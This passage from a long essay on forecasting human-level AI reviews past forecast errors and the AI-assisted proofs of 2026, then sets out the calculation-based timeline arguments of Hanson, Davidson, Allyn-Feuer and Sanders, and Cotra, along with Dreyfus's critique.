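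Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five famous predictions and marked four as missed, all four because they were too early. This seems to conflict with Todd's findings, largely because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. In an example from *2025 in AI predictions*, one forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. No model did, but less than a year later the forecast looked far better than most on the subject.

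### The mathematics of 2026

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. In December 2024, the fourth AI Impacts survey asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open problem of this type. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. If the survey's median had come from a constant chance per year, the chance of a solution by then would have been $1 - 2^{-1.75/29}$, or about 4%.

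*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the six months around that result. In May an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This was the first fairly well-known problem resolved by a language model. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes. The same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

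The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}.$$

The sum converges when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function from there to almost all complex numbers. The extended function is zero at the negative even integers. Under the hypothesis, every other zero has real part exactly $\frac{1}{2}$. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from $\int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}$ by no more than a constant times $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$.

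Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Such a proof can still mislead if the formal statement differs even slightly from the one mathematicians meant. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. They used two independent tools to compare the theorem with the standard formal statement, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

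*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore a better example of what an expert can do with AI than of AI working alone. Nobody yet understands the whole argument, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Forecasters had expected this kind of result to come later, too. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

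Some forecasts had even moved in the wrong direction. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, went from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, three months before Navier–Stokes. Only 17 people took part, and the question requires a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds time. Still, after eighteen months of rapid progress, the forecasters expected a longer wait. The expert panel did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

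The 2054 date is also odd because, a year earlier, researchers had given a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2047. The two answers imply that proving a great theorem is harder for machines than every job people do. That isn't contradictory, since hardly any human worker can prove one either, but few people would have guessed that machines would prove a great theorem before they could do every human job.

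### AI 2027 and a bet

The scenario *AI 2027* was unusually specific, which makes it easier to score than vague forecasts. It described, in dated stages, how AI would progress from 2025 until it took over its own development during 2027. Its writers graded the first part early in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its market valuation and the speed-up of AI research were behind. The score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

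The figure of 65% depends on how one averages. It gives each category equal weight, and averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75%. To turn a pace into dates, let $t_0$ be the scenario's publication in April 2025 and $r$ the pace. An event that the scenario puts at time $t$ then arrives at

$$t' = t_0 + \frac{t - t_0}{r}.$$

With $r = 0.65$, the events forecast for 2027 would run from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The writers shifted this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

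The score then rose. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given that much acceleration less than a 4% chance.

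They also moved their dates later during 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought them forward again after coding agents improved faster than expected. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but these changes suggest that a few months of news can shift even a careful forecast by a year or more. The formula also assumes that the scenario is right about the later steps. A good score for 2025 and 2026 is evidence about the speed of the early steps, which are also the easiest to measure.

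Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, have a bet that covers later steps. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage needs a $\frac{10}{11}$ chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even, so accepting those odds implied great confidence. But in January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%.

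The bet is still open, with a year to run. Some of the tasks look within reach or done, such as answering questions about a new novel. Alpöge's result makes it much easier to believe that AI could manage another, translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. But three of the ten tasks Marcus and Brundage chose call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Brundage wins only if AI manages at least eight tasks, so it must manage at least one of these three. Judges might accept the mathematics of 2026 as a discovery of that rank, or decide that mathematics isn't the kind of science the task meant. Either way, the choice of tasks matters enough that Marcus could win the bet in a year when AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

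### From past errors to the remaining distance

Forecasters were too optimistic before about 2020 and have been too pessimistic since 2022, but most of the forecasts were about different things. Simon expected machines to do all human work, and Hinton expected them to make one profession redundant. The forecasts that have proved too slow since 2022 are mostly about test scores and mathematics. The shift from optimism to pessimism therefore gives little reason to expect the next error to be optimistic again.

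Forecasts about work were often still too early during the same years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger marks both forecasts as missed. But both men are prominent and have products to sell, and Todd points out that most of the more typical forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

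Progress in the physical world has been even slower, both in AI and in other fields. The people who underestimated language models in the 2022 tournament also overestimated climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. A developer can raise a test score by training a better model, but someone has to pay for and build a carbon capture plant or a fleet of driverless taxis, and make it work in the physical world. Revenue is the main exception, because customers bought AI services much faster than even enthusiasts expected.

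How far, then, should the mathematics of 2026 bring forward a date for human-level AI? Suppose that human-level AI has to be able to solve great open problems. Let $H$ be the event that human-level AI exists by 2047, and $M$ the event that AI can solve such problems by then. Since $H$ cannot happen without $M$,

$$P(H \mid M) = \frac{P(H)}{P(M)}.$$

Someone who gave $H$ a probability of 50% and $M$ 80% should raise $H$ modestly, to about 63%, on learning that $M$ is true. The early date justifies a bigger increase only if whatever made progress in mathematics so fast will also work on the other things people do.

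Opinions differ on whether AI progress in some fields will carry over to others. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar point about the recent acceleration of AI research. People who forecast late dates usually expect a bottleneck outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, and faster AI research doesn't rule that out.

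Mitchell's 2021 paper allows a rough test because it lists some things that had proved easier for machines and others that had proved hardest. Solving complex mathematical problems was already on the easier list, so the proofs are weaker evidence against her kind of scepticism than against the survey's forecast of 2054. But carrying on a conversation was on the hard list, along with walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone, and ChatGPT came out the following year. Machines have therefore also succeeded in an area where sceptics did not expect them to.

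A forecaster's recent accuracy also doesn't show whether their date for human-level AI is right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks facing humanity by 2100. Those risk questions were about catastrophe, not the date of human-level AI, but AI Digest respondents with early HLMI dates also scored about as well as those with late ones.

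The recent misses count heavily against one reason for a late date, that some intellectual task with checkable answers will remain too hard for machines for decades. Researchers said this about great mathematical problems, and in less than two years their forecast proved wrong by more than twenty-five years. Someone who expects human-level AI in the 2100s because of such tasks should move the date much earlier, but there is much less reason to do so if the expectation rests on household robots or on work whose answers are hard to check.

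## Calculations that put human-level AI decades or centuries away

Some forecasters calculate a date for human-level AI. They start from something they can measure or estimate, such as how far the field has come or how much computing a brain does, and extrapolate from it to human-level AI. A calculated date is easier to argue with than a survey median because anyone can see which inputs produced it. Usually one or two of those inputs almost entirely determine the date.

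### Dividing the distance by the pace

The economist Robin Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993 and went back to an AI conference in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that research on probability, the area he knew best, had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in about twenty years, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

If a field covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $T$ years and keeps the same pace, the time left is

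$$T\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right).$$

With $T = 20$, this gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many. He later settled on two to four centuries.

Over the next five years Hanson put the question to about fifteen experts, mostly at conferences and workshops. They had to judge their field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise define it by whatever had gone well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers by field, and they varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. In constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, Boi Faltings thought machines had passed human level twenty years before.

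In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist also argues that AI is still too far off to make building up a field of people to prepare for it useful, partly because useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. On that view, most work on the ethics of human-level machines would be premature too.

Grace and colleagues asked a very similar question in 2023 and got a median of 19 years, or 2042. Their respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, how long they had worked there, and how much of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) had already compared Hanson's answers with those from the 2016 survey:

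| Who answered | Answers | Median years to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 (from 2020) |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the area | 8 | 142 (from 2020) |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 (from 2020) |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 (from 2020) |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 (from 2020) |

Experience explains a good part of the difference. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, while the median respondent in 2023 had about five. Hanson also covered older areas, such as knowledge representation, that the surveys of machine-learning researchers mostly missed.

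Researchers' estimates depend on how long they have worked in the field, because progress has not been steady. Suppose a field's yearly progress doubles every five years, and the field covers 10% of the distance to human-level AI in its first twenty years. A researcher who has been there from the start and assumes a constant pace will expect another 180 years. A colleague who saw only the last five years, when progress was faster, will expect another 84 by the same method. If the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in only 16 more years.

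In 2023, 60% of researchers said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. Because of this reported acceleration, Grace and colleagues call the 19-year figure an overestimate. Their published formula also counts from when the respondent started in the area, so unless they subtracted the years already worked, the remaining wait is even shorter. AI Impacts mentions that the short timelines may instead reflect newcomers overrating the progress they have seen.

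Computing power gives a separate reason to doubt the 372-year figure. In the two decades before Hanson's first estimate, the computing available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. Keeping up "current rates" for 372 years would require between eighteen and nineteen more thousandfold increases, a total factor of about $10^{56}$. The largest training run would then need more energy than all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. A defender of the long date could reply that computing will stop growing long before then, slowing progress and making the wait even longer. But then the estimate no longer rests on the past pace, and it needs another argument for why intelligence should take so much.

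Cardie estimated that language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years. At a constant pace, the rest would take another eighty years, until 2093, but language models already translate and answer questions about as well as people do. The same method gives about two thousand years for robotic grasping. That figure is hard to believe, although grasping has lagged, as the estimate implied.

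The 19-year figure is also uncertain because, as Grace and colleagues point out, nobody knows what share of the subfields has to reach human level before AI as a whole does. One very successful method might make most of the others unnecessary, or a single difficult area might delay the whole field. Hanson's calculation still gives a reason to expect slow progress in the areas that have not sped up, but very little reason to expect that the areas that have will take centuries.

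### Seventy years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AGI without judging how far the field has come. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet, then asks what chance this person should give to success in the coming decades.

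Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance $p$ of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster spreads belief over the possible values of $p$ with the density $b(1-p)^{b-1}$. A larger $b$ means more initial pessimism, and the chance of success in the first year is $1/(b+1)$. Each failure multiplies the density by $(1-p)$, so after $n$ failures it becomes $(b+n)(1-p)^{b+n-1}$. The chance of failing in all of the next $m$ years is then

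$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(b+n)(1-p)^{b+n-1}\,dp = \frac{b+n}{b+n+m}.$$

So $b$ works like a number of imaginary failed years that the forecaster adds before the start of AI research. The probability of human-level AI reaches 50% after $m = b+n$ more years.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used $b = 1$ to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For AI this is a strange choice, because it means that the founders had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson prefers a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With seventy failed years from 1956 to 2026, the formula gives:

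| First-year chance | $b$ | Chance within 50 years | Years to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 41% | 71 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 23% | 169 |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 12% | 369 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 4% | 1,069 |

Most of the 369-year wait comes from the formula's starting assumption rather than from AI's long record of disappointment. Seventy years without AGI only lower the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The formula gives a very late date only if it starts from the assumption that, as of 1956, AGI would probably take centuries.

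Davidson based the 1 in 300 figure on classes of past projects that resemble AGI in some way. One class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, and Davidson's eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Technologies that transformed the nature of work are much rarer and point to a lower chance. Davidson considers all these arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. This is the most important number in the calculation, and the evidence for it is the weakest. With $b = 99$, the even-odds date would be two centuries earlier than with $b = 299$.

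The result also changes if trials count effort instead of years. Suppose a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. Davidson estimates that AI research grew by about 11% a year, compared with about 4.3% for American research as a whole. Each calendar year then counts as

$$\frac{\ln 1.11}{\ln 1.043} \approx 2.5$$

ordinary years of research, both for the past failures and for the future attempts. With $b = 299$, the chance within fifty years of 2026 rises from 12% to about 21%, and the wait for even odds falls from 369 years to about 190. That assumes 11% growth for nearly two more centuries, which would need far more researchers than there are people.

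Computing power has grown faster still. If a trial is a 1% increase in the computing behind the largest training run, the next decade or two may hold as many trials as several decades of the past. Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036, made in 2021, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
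| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined these approaches, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2100 figure is one of the few careful estimates that human-level AI is unlikely this century.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework with diagrams. A reader of the version posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", and that even if it had, the odds of success on it couldn't be used to estimate the odds on later ones. Davidson accepts that the chance of success is not really constant, but argues that the results depend on the inputs and not on this simplification. Davidson also tried models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. Their odds were much lower in the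 early decades but later came within a factor of two of the simple model's, because Davidson left open how many steps remained.

The more serious limitation, which Davidson built in on purpose, is that the person in isolation knows nothing about what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term odds too high, since the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same ignorance probably makes them too low. Anyone who has heard of current systems should treat the 12% only as a starting point. If the proofs and other abilities of current models are ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives within fifty years as in one where it doesn't, then 12% becomes about 58%. The factor of ten is only an illustration.

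### Ten steps and a product of 0.4%

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a much more detailed calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). They listed ten things that have to go right, estimated how likely each was assuming the earlier ones had gone right, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
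| AI systems can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running them costs less than $25 an hour for human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

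The first five multiply to about 1.1% and the last five to about 38%, so the product is

$$0.011 \times 0.38 \approx 0.004.$$

Their target requires machines that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at a competitive price. An AI system that outperformed everyone but was too expensive would not count, nor would a cheap system with serious gaps in its abilities.

Multiplying many probabilities gives a small number even if each looks generous. This makes people suspicious of the method, partly because the steps may not be independent. Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Now suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy, giving each step a 90% chance, or hard, giving each a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is about 30%.

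Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did allow for this. Their 46% for chips and electricity, for example, assumes that the algorithms, the cheap running costs and the robots already exist, and would otherwise have been far lower. Their formula is then correct, since the probability of several events together always equals a product of conditional probabilities. But such probabilities are hard to estimate. Forecasters who thought the first three steps had a 4% chance have to imagine being badly wrong about AI three times, then estimate the chance of the robots using whatever better theory of the world would have led them to expect all three, and most people adjust their views too little when they do this.

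A long comment on the Effective Altruism Forum objects instead that the ten steps leave out alternative routes. Much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and AI that automated research could help to solve robotics. The commenter compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above its own average. The true chance is one half, but the method gives $1/2^5$, or about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny making this mistake, and their third step does allow for algorithms more efficient than the brain. Their treatment of derailments is harder to defend, because the multiplication works only if a war or a depression stops the goal from being reached by 2043. A three-year delay would do that only if the goal would otherwise have been reached in the last three years of the period.

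The lowest number in the table, the 16% for cost, is based on a comparison with the brain. On the commenter's reading, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take a single firing of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, to be worth one to ten million arithmetic operations. A human brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, so if each fired just once a second, the total would be at least $10^{20}$ operations a second. Davidson uses $10^{15}$, an estimate by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith. The commenter objected that, by the higher figure, matching human vision would need millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, although machines already matched people on many visual tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they expect AI to be far more efficient than the brain at some tasks, and that early AGI would be expensive and uneven.

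Three and a half years later, progress on the steps has been uneven. It is harder to doubt the algorithms now that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need. The commenter had pointed out that developers can speed up learning by running thousands of copies of a system in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that the need for real-world practice would still slow it down, as when an AI has to learn to teach children to swim without any child drowning. The commenter was mostly right about work on a computer. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had also noted that machines were learning to drive more slowly than teenagers, and companies did need years of expensive testing on the roads.

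If we generously treat the first three steps as certain and keep everything else in the table the same, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 10%, or about 17% if we consider only mental work and leave out robots. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that anything above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities. The rest of their case depends on factories, power stations and political accidents. These can delay human-level AI, but they give no reason to think the task itself is especially hard.

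### From a child's brain to the whole of evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, approached the question through computing power. Researchers can estimate how much calculation nature used to produce human intelligence, and when developers will be able to afford that much. They measure calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. Cotra called the estimates from nature "biological anchors."

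The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does during childhood. If a brain does about $10^{15}$ operations a second, then over thirty years, or roughly $10^9$ seconds, it does $10^{24}$ FLOP. The highest anchor is evolution, the computation done by the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors and the animals that lived alongside them, which Cotra estimated at about $10^{41}$ FLOP.

Most of Cotra's probability lay between these extremes. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains the calculation for this part, which starts with an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain, with perhaps $10^{15}$ weights (GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about $10^{11}$). Results from smaller networks suggest that training it would take $H \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, where $H$ is the "horizon", or how long the system must wait to learn how well it did. Measured in seconds,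 $H$ is about 1 for playing a slot machine and about $3 \times 10^8$ for starting a company and learning ten years later whether it worked.

The anchors differ by a factor of $10^{17}$, and how long that takes to cross depends on money. Davidson's inputs allow a rough comparison. They have the price of computing falling a hundredfold in 16 years, or tenfold in eight. Between 2012 and 2018, spending on the largest training runs also rose by more than ten times every two years. Starting from GPT-3, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the waits are as follows:

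| Anchor | FLOP | Years from 2020, prices fall but spending is flat | Years from 2020, spending also rises tenfold every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{24}$ | 4 | 1 |
| Brain-sized network, one-second horizon | $10^{30}$ | 52 | 10 |
| Brain-sized network, ten-year horizon | $3 \times 10^{38}$ | 120 | 24 |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 140 | 28 |

The same method can therefore produce almost any date from 2021 to 2160. Nobody could sustain the faster rate for 28 years, because by the mid-2030s one training run would cost more than the world produces in a year. Cotra allowed for slower spending growth and better algorithms, spread the probability over the anchors, and got a median in the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved this to about 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion.

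Davidson's formula can use these anchors too, if it counts factors of ten instead of years. Suppose AGI needs at least $10^{21}$ FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks while developers fix the bugs, and had even odds at the outset of arriving by $10^{41}$. Then $b$ is 20 factors of ten, and GPT-3 had used up about 2.5 of them without success. Davidson expected between 3.3 and 6.3 more by 2036. The chance of success by then is

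$$1 - \frac{22.5}{22.5 + 3.3} \approx 13\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - \frac{22.5}{22.5 + 6.3} \approx 22\%.$$

Even someone who bases a forecast on evolution should allow a fair chance that human-level AI will arrive early, because the evolution anchor is a median estimate, not a minimum.

Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. The roboticist Hans Moravec used much the same method in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to Alexander's post on the anchors, Moravec was nearly right about the growth of processing power, and his estimate of the brain's computation was only a hundred times lower than Cotra's. Yet there was still no human-level AI in 2010. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case against Cotra, because people can forecast hardware accurately without being able to predict whether anyone will know what to do with it.

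Cotra seems to have erred in the other direction. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that her premises were "impressively correct" but her conclusion was about twenty years too late. He mainly blames her for underestimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. In the same post, also carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), he writes that a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". That claim is too strong, since the expert panel's conditional median that spring was still 2050.

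*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that working out how much computing AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. According to the reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's model but replaced the anchors with his own estimates. The method does seem to have survived without the anchors. Forecasters still compare a requirement with a trend, and Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing among the few inputs with real predictive value. But biology turned out to be a poor guide to the requirement. Developers passed the lifetime anchor within a few years of GPT-3 without reaching human level, and the systems that proved the great theorems of 2026 used far less computing than evolution did.

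### Whether our own evolution hides the difficulty

Evolution produced human intelligence with about $10^{41}$ operations. This appears to set an upper limit on the computation needed for human-level AI, since engineers can plan ahead and should need no more than a blind process did. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that evolution's success on Earth may have been unusual, because only planets where intelligence evolved have observers. Even if it evolved on just one suitable planet in ten billion, the people there would find that evolution had succeeded on theirs.

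Let $q$ be the chance that a planet like the early Earth produces intelligent life. Someone who wanted to repeat evolution would on average have to run it $1/q$ times, at a cost of

$$\frac{10^{41}}{q} \text{ FLOP}.$$

If $q$ is one in ten billion, this is $10^{51}$. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every eight years, the extra factor of ten billion adds eighty years to the wait. A small enough $q$ could add centuries, and our existence alone cannot rule that out.

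Other evidence can narrow it down. If an ability evolved several times in separate branches of life, it was probably not a fluke, at least once their common ancestor existed. Crows and octopuses both solve problems, and their last common ancestor lived more than half a billion years ago and had at most a very simple brain. Timing also helps. On the rare planets that complete several very unlikely steps before time runs out, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time. The stretch from apes to humans took only a few million years out of roughly four billion, so it is unlikely to contain many such steps.

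The hard steps could still lie earlier, for example in the origin of complex cells, which a programmer doesn't have to evolve. A hard step makes AI harder only if an engineer would also have to repeat it, and the evidence from crows and octopuses suggests that few such steps came after the first simple nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection loses some or all of its force, depending on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is disputed.

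The estimate of $10^{41}$ is also weak because it counts only what happened inside nervous systems, while a simulated animal also needs a world with things to see, eat and run away from. In the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, a commenter guesses that shortcuts could cut the computation for such a simulation by a factor of a million, and adds that developers will never get near the evolution anchor anyway. That is probably the best reason not to worry much about $q$. It matters if AI needs a rerun of evolution, but developers have found that they can get human abilities with less computation by using text that humans have already written.

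### If growth in computing slows down

One argument for late dates shares most of the optimists' assumptions. According to this argument, AI has improved quickly because developers kept using far more computing power, and progress will slow because they cannot keep doing so. Human-level AI would then arrive either fairly soon, while computing power is still growing quickly, or much later.

Spending has the clearest limit. When it rises tenfold every two years and computing prices fall tenfold every eight, the largest training run grows tenfold about every 19 months. Once spending levels off, growth depends only on falling prices, and the same increase takes eight years. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine the previous decade with half as much of each input. The researchers expected the greatest loss of progress from a slower fall in the cost of computing.

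Better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. Davidson cites an OpenAI study in which the computing needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test fell 44-fold in seven years, or about tenfold every four years. Combined with falling prices, this would still let effective computing grow tenfold every 2.8 years after spending had levelled off. Growth would then slow by a factor of about two and a half rather than five.

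The length of the wait depends on how much more effective computing human-level AI still needs when the slowdown begins. If it needs a thousand times more, the wait is about eight years. If it needs ten billion times more, the wait is 28 years with better algorithms and 80 years without them. This calculation gives decades quite easily, but it gives centuries only if AI needs far more than ten billion times as much effective computing and algorithms more or less stop improving. Algorithmic progress might slow down, because researchers need computing to test new ideas, but a complete stop would be surprising.

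Electricity and chips could become limits before money does. A company can raise billions in a few months but can't build a power station or a chip factory that fast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's fifth step is about this limit, and the 46% probability they give it already assumes that AI is good enough for everyone to want more of it.

Data is the limit that has changed most. Pre-training needs good human writing, which is in limited supply. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research found signs that pre-training was giving weaker returns than before, since GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pre-trained model than its predecessors. Yet the length of software task that models could complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs, kept growing on or above its earlier trend. Reinforcement learning was now driving much of the progress, so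 a forecast based only on pre-training might have wrongly predicted a plateau. Redwood Research warned that reinforcement learning might also run into diminishing returns, and that nobody had scaled it up for long enough to know.

Reinforcement learning also changes what counts as data, because it relies more on scored attempts than on human writing. A computer can check a proof or run a program millions of times a day, so mathematics and software have almost unlimited practice material. Nobody can score a ten-year business plan or a child's upbringing that quickly. Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, argued in September 2026 that data bottlenecks will slow an AI-driven acceleration of research but not prevent it. A shortage of scored attempts would hold back some abilities for much longer than others, and moral judgement could well be one of them, because it has no set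 of correct answers to score against.

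## Theoretical arguments that human-level AI is very hard or impossible

Forecasts based on computing power assume that some affordable amount of computing and data would be enough for human-level AI. Several philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists deny this. Some think that one popular method cannot lead to human-level AI, and others think that no computer could ever achieve it.

### Dreyfus on rules and first steps

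The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, when most programs consisted of symbols and rules that people had written by hand. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program of this kind can use only knowledge that someone has put into explicit rules.
2. Skilled people mostly don't work from rules. An experienced nurse sees at once what matters about a patient, thanks to a body, habits and years among other people.
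3. Writing this skill down would take further rules about when each rule applies, then rules for applying those, without end.
4. Programs of this kind will therefore never reach human-level intelligence.

The expert systems of the 1980s supported Dreyfus's argument. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules, and they failed in unfamiliar situations. Mitchell explains that the specialists relied on knowledge they were not conscious of, so the rules did not include it.

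The argument's first premise does not hold for language models. They run on computers that follow rules of arithmetic, but nobody wrote a rule for what makes a joke rude. Training adjusted the weights until the model's output resembled what people write. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, recall that Dreyfus met hostility from researchers working with symbols and a warmer reception from those working with neural networks. This difference makes sense, because the argument is a good reason to prefer learning to hand-written rules.

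Dreyfus also rejected the usual defence of early programs, that they were a modest start, and called it the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison is a fair warning, but it assumes what Dreyfus had to prove, that the early methods have as little in common with the goal as climbing a tree has with reaching the moon. He argued for this independently in the case of rule-based programs, but extending the comparison to language models would require a new argument.

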